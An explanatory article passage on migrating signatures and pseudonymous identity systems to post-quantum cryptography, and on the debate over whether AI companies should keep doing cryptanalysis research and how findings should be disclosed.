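Step 5 is essential. While a service still accepts old-style credentials, a forger who has broken the old method can ignore the new one.

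The double signature in step 2 is called a hybrid, and a forger has to break both methods to fake it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages hybrids that combine methods with different foundations, which would also protect users if someone found a practical attack on structured lattices. Adding Ed25519 to ML-DSA-44 makes the signature only 2.6% longer. But hybrids don't protect anonymity in the same way, because if a person's phone sends two proofs and either could expose their secret, an attacker only needs to break the weaker one.

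Pseudonyms are harder to replace than signatures. If a new method gives everyone a new pseudonym, their reputations and bans don't carry over. Users can prevent this by proving that their old and new pseudonyms share a secret, but they have to do it while the old method is still secure. Once that method is broken, a forger could claim somebody else's account.

Some hardware can't be updated. A passport issued today may be valid for ten years, and its chip will carry the same signature throughout. An issuer that enrols people by passport therefore relies on the passport's cryptography, however modern its own is.

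Planning also reduces disruption. Soghoian warns that panic could lead to a rushed repeat of the year-2000 software upgrade, without the years of testing, and that the change itself could take down important systems. Britain's cybersecurity agency likewise recommends a "measured approach" for most users.

### Should AI companies keep looking?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), by the MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, argues that a system should earn confidence by surviving determined attacks. She supports careful disclosure, including giving people time to repair deployed systems, but opposes slowing the research. Mathematical discoveries can't be confined to one country or a few laboratories, so a pause among legitimate researchers wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

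Goldwasser has a commercial interest in cryptography because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data. Still, a recent example supports the argument. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes an AI-found attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, that Anthropic published in July 2026. Such a flaw is far easier to fix if it is found before millions of devices depend on the scheme.

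The case for restricting AI code-breaking is that a model may find an attack in weeks, while replacing the cryptographic method takes years. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and limit what commercial users can do (The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, adds that the agency could see findings first, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. Soghoian describes the pause as a shutdown the NSA has already imposed.

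Limits on publishing a working attack are easier to justify than limits on looking for one. But secrecy deprives people designing identity systems of useful information. Anthropic gave outside cryptographers the lattice papers two weeks before releasing them, and they published their assessment the same day as the papers. Designers could see which kinds of lattice were affected and how far the attack was from being practical. They know only that the undisclosed weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, which don't include an anonymous credential.
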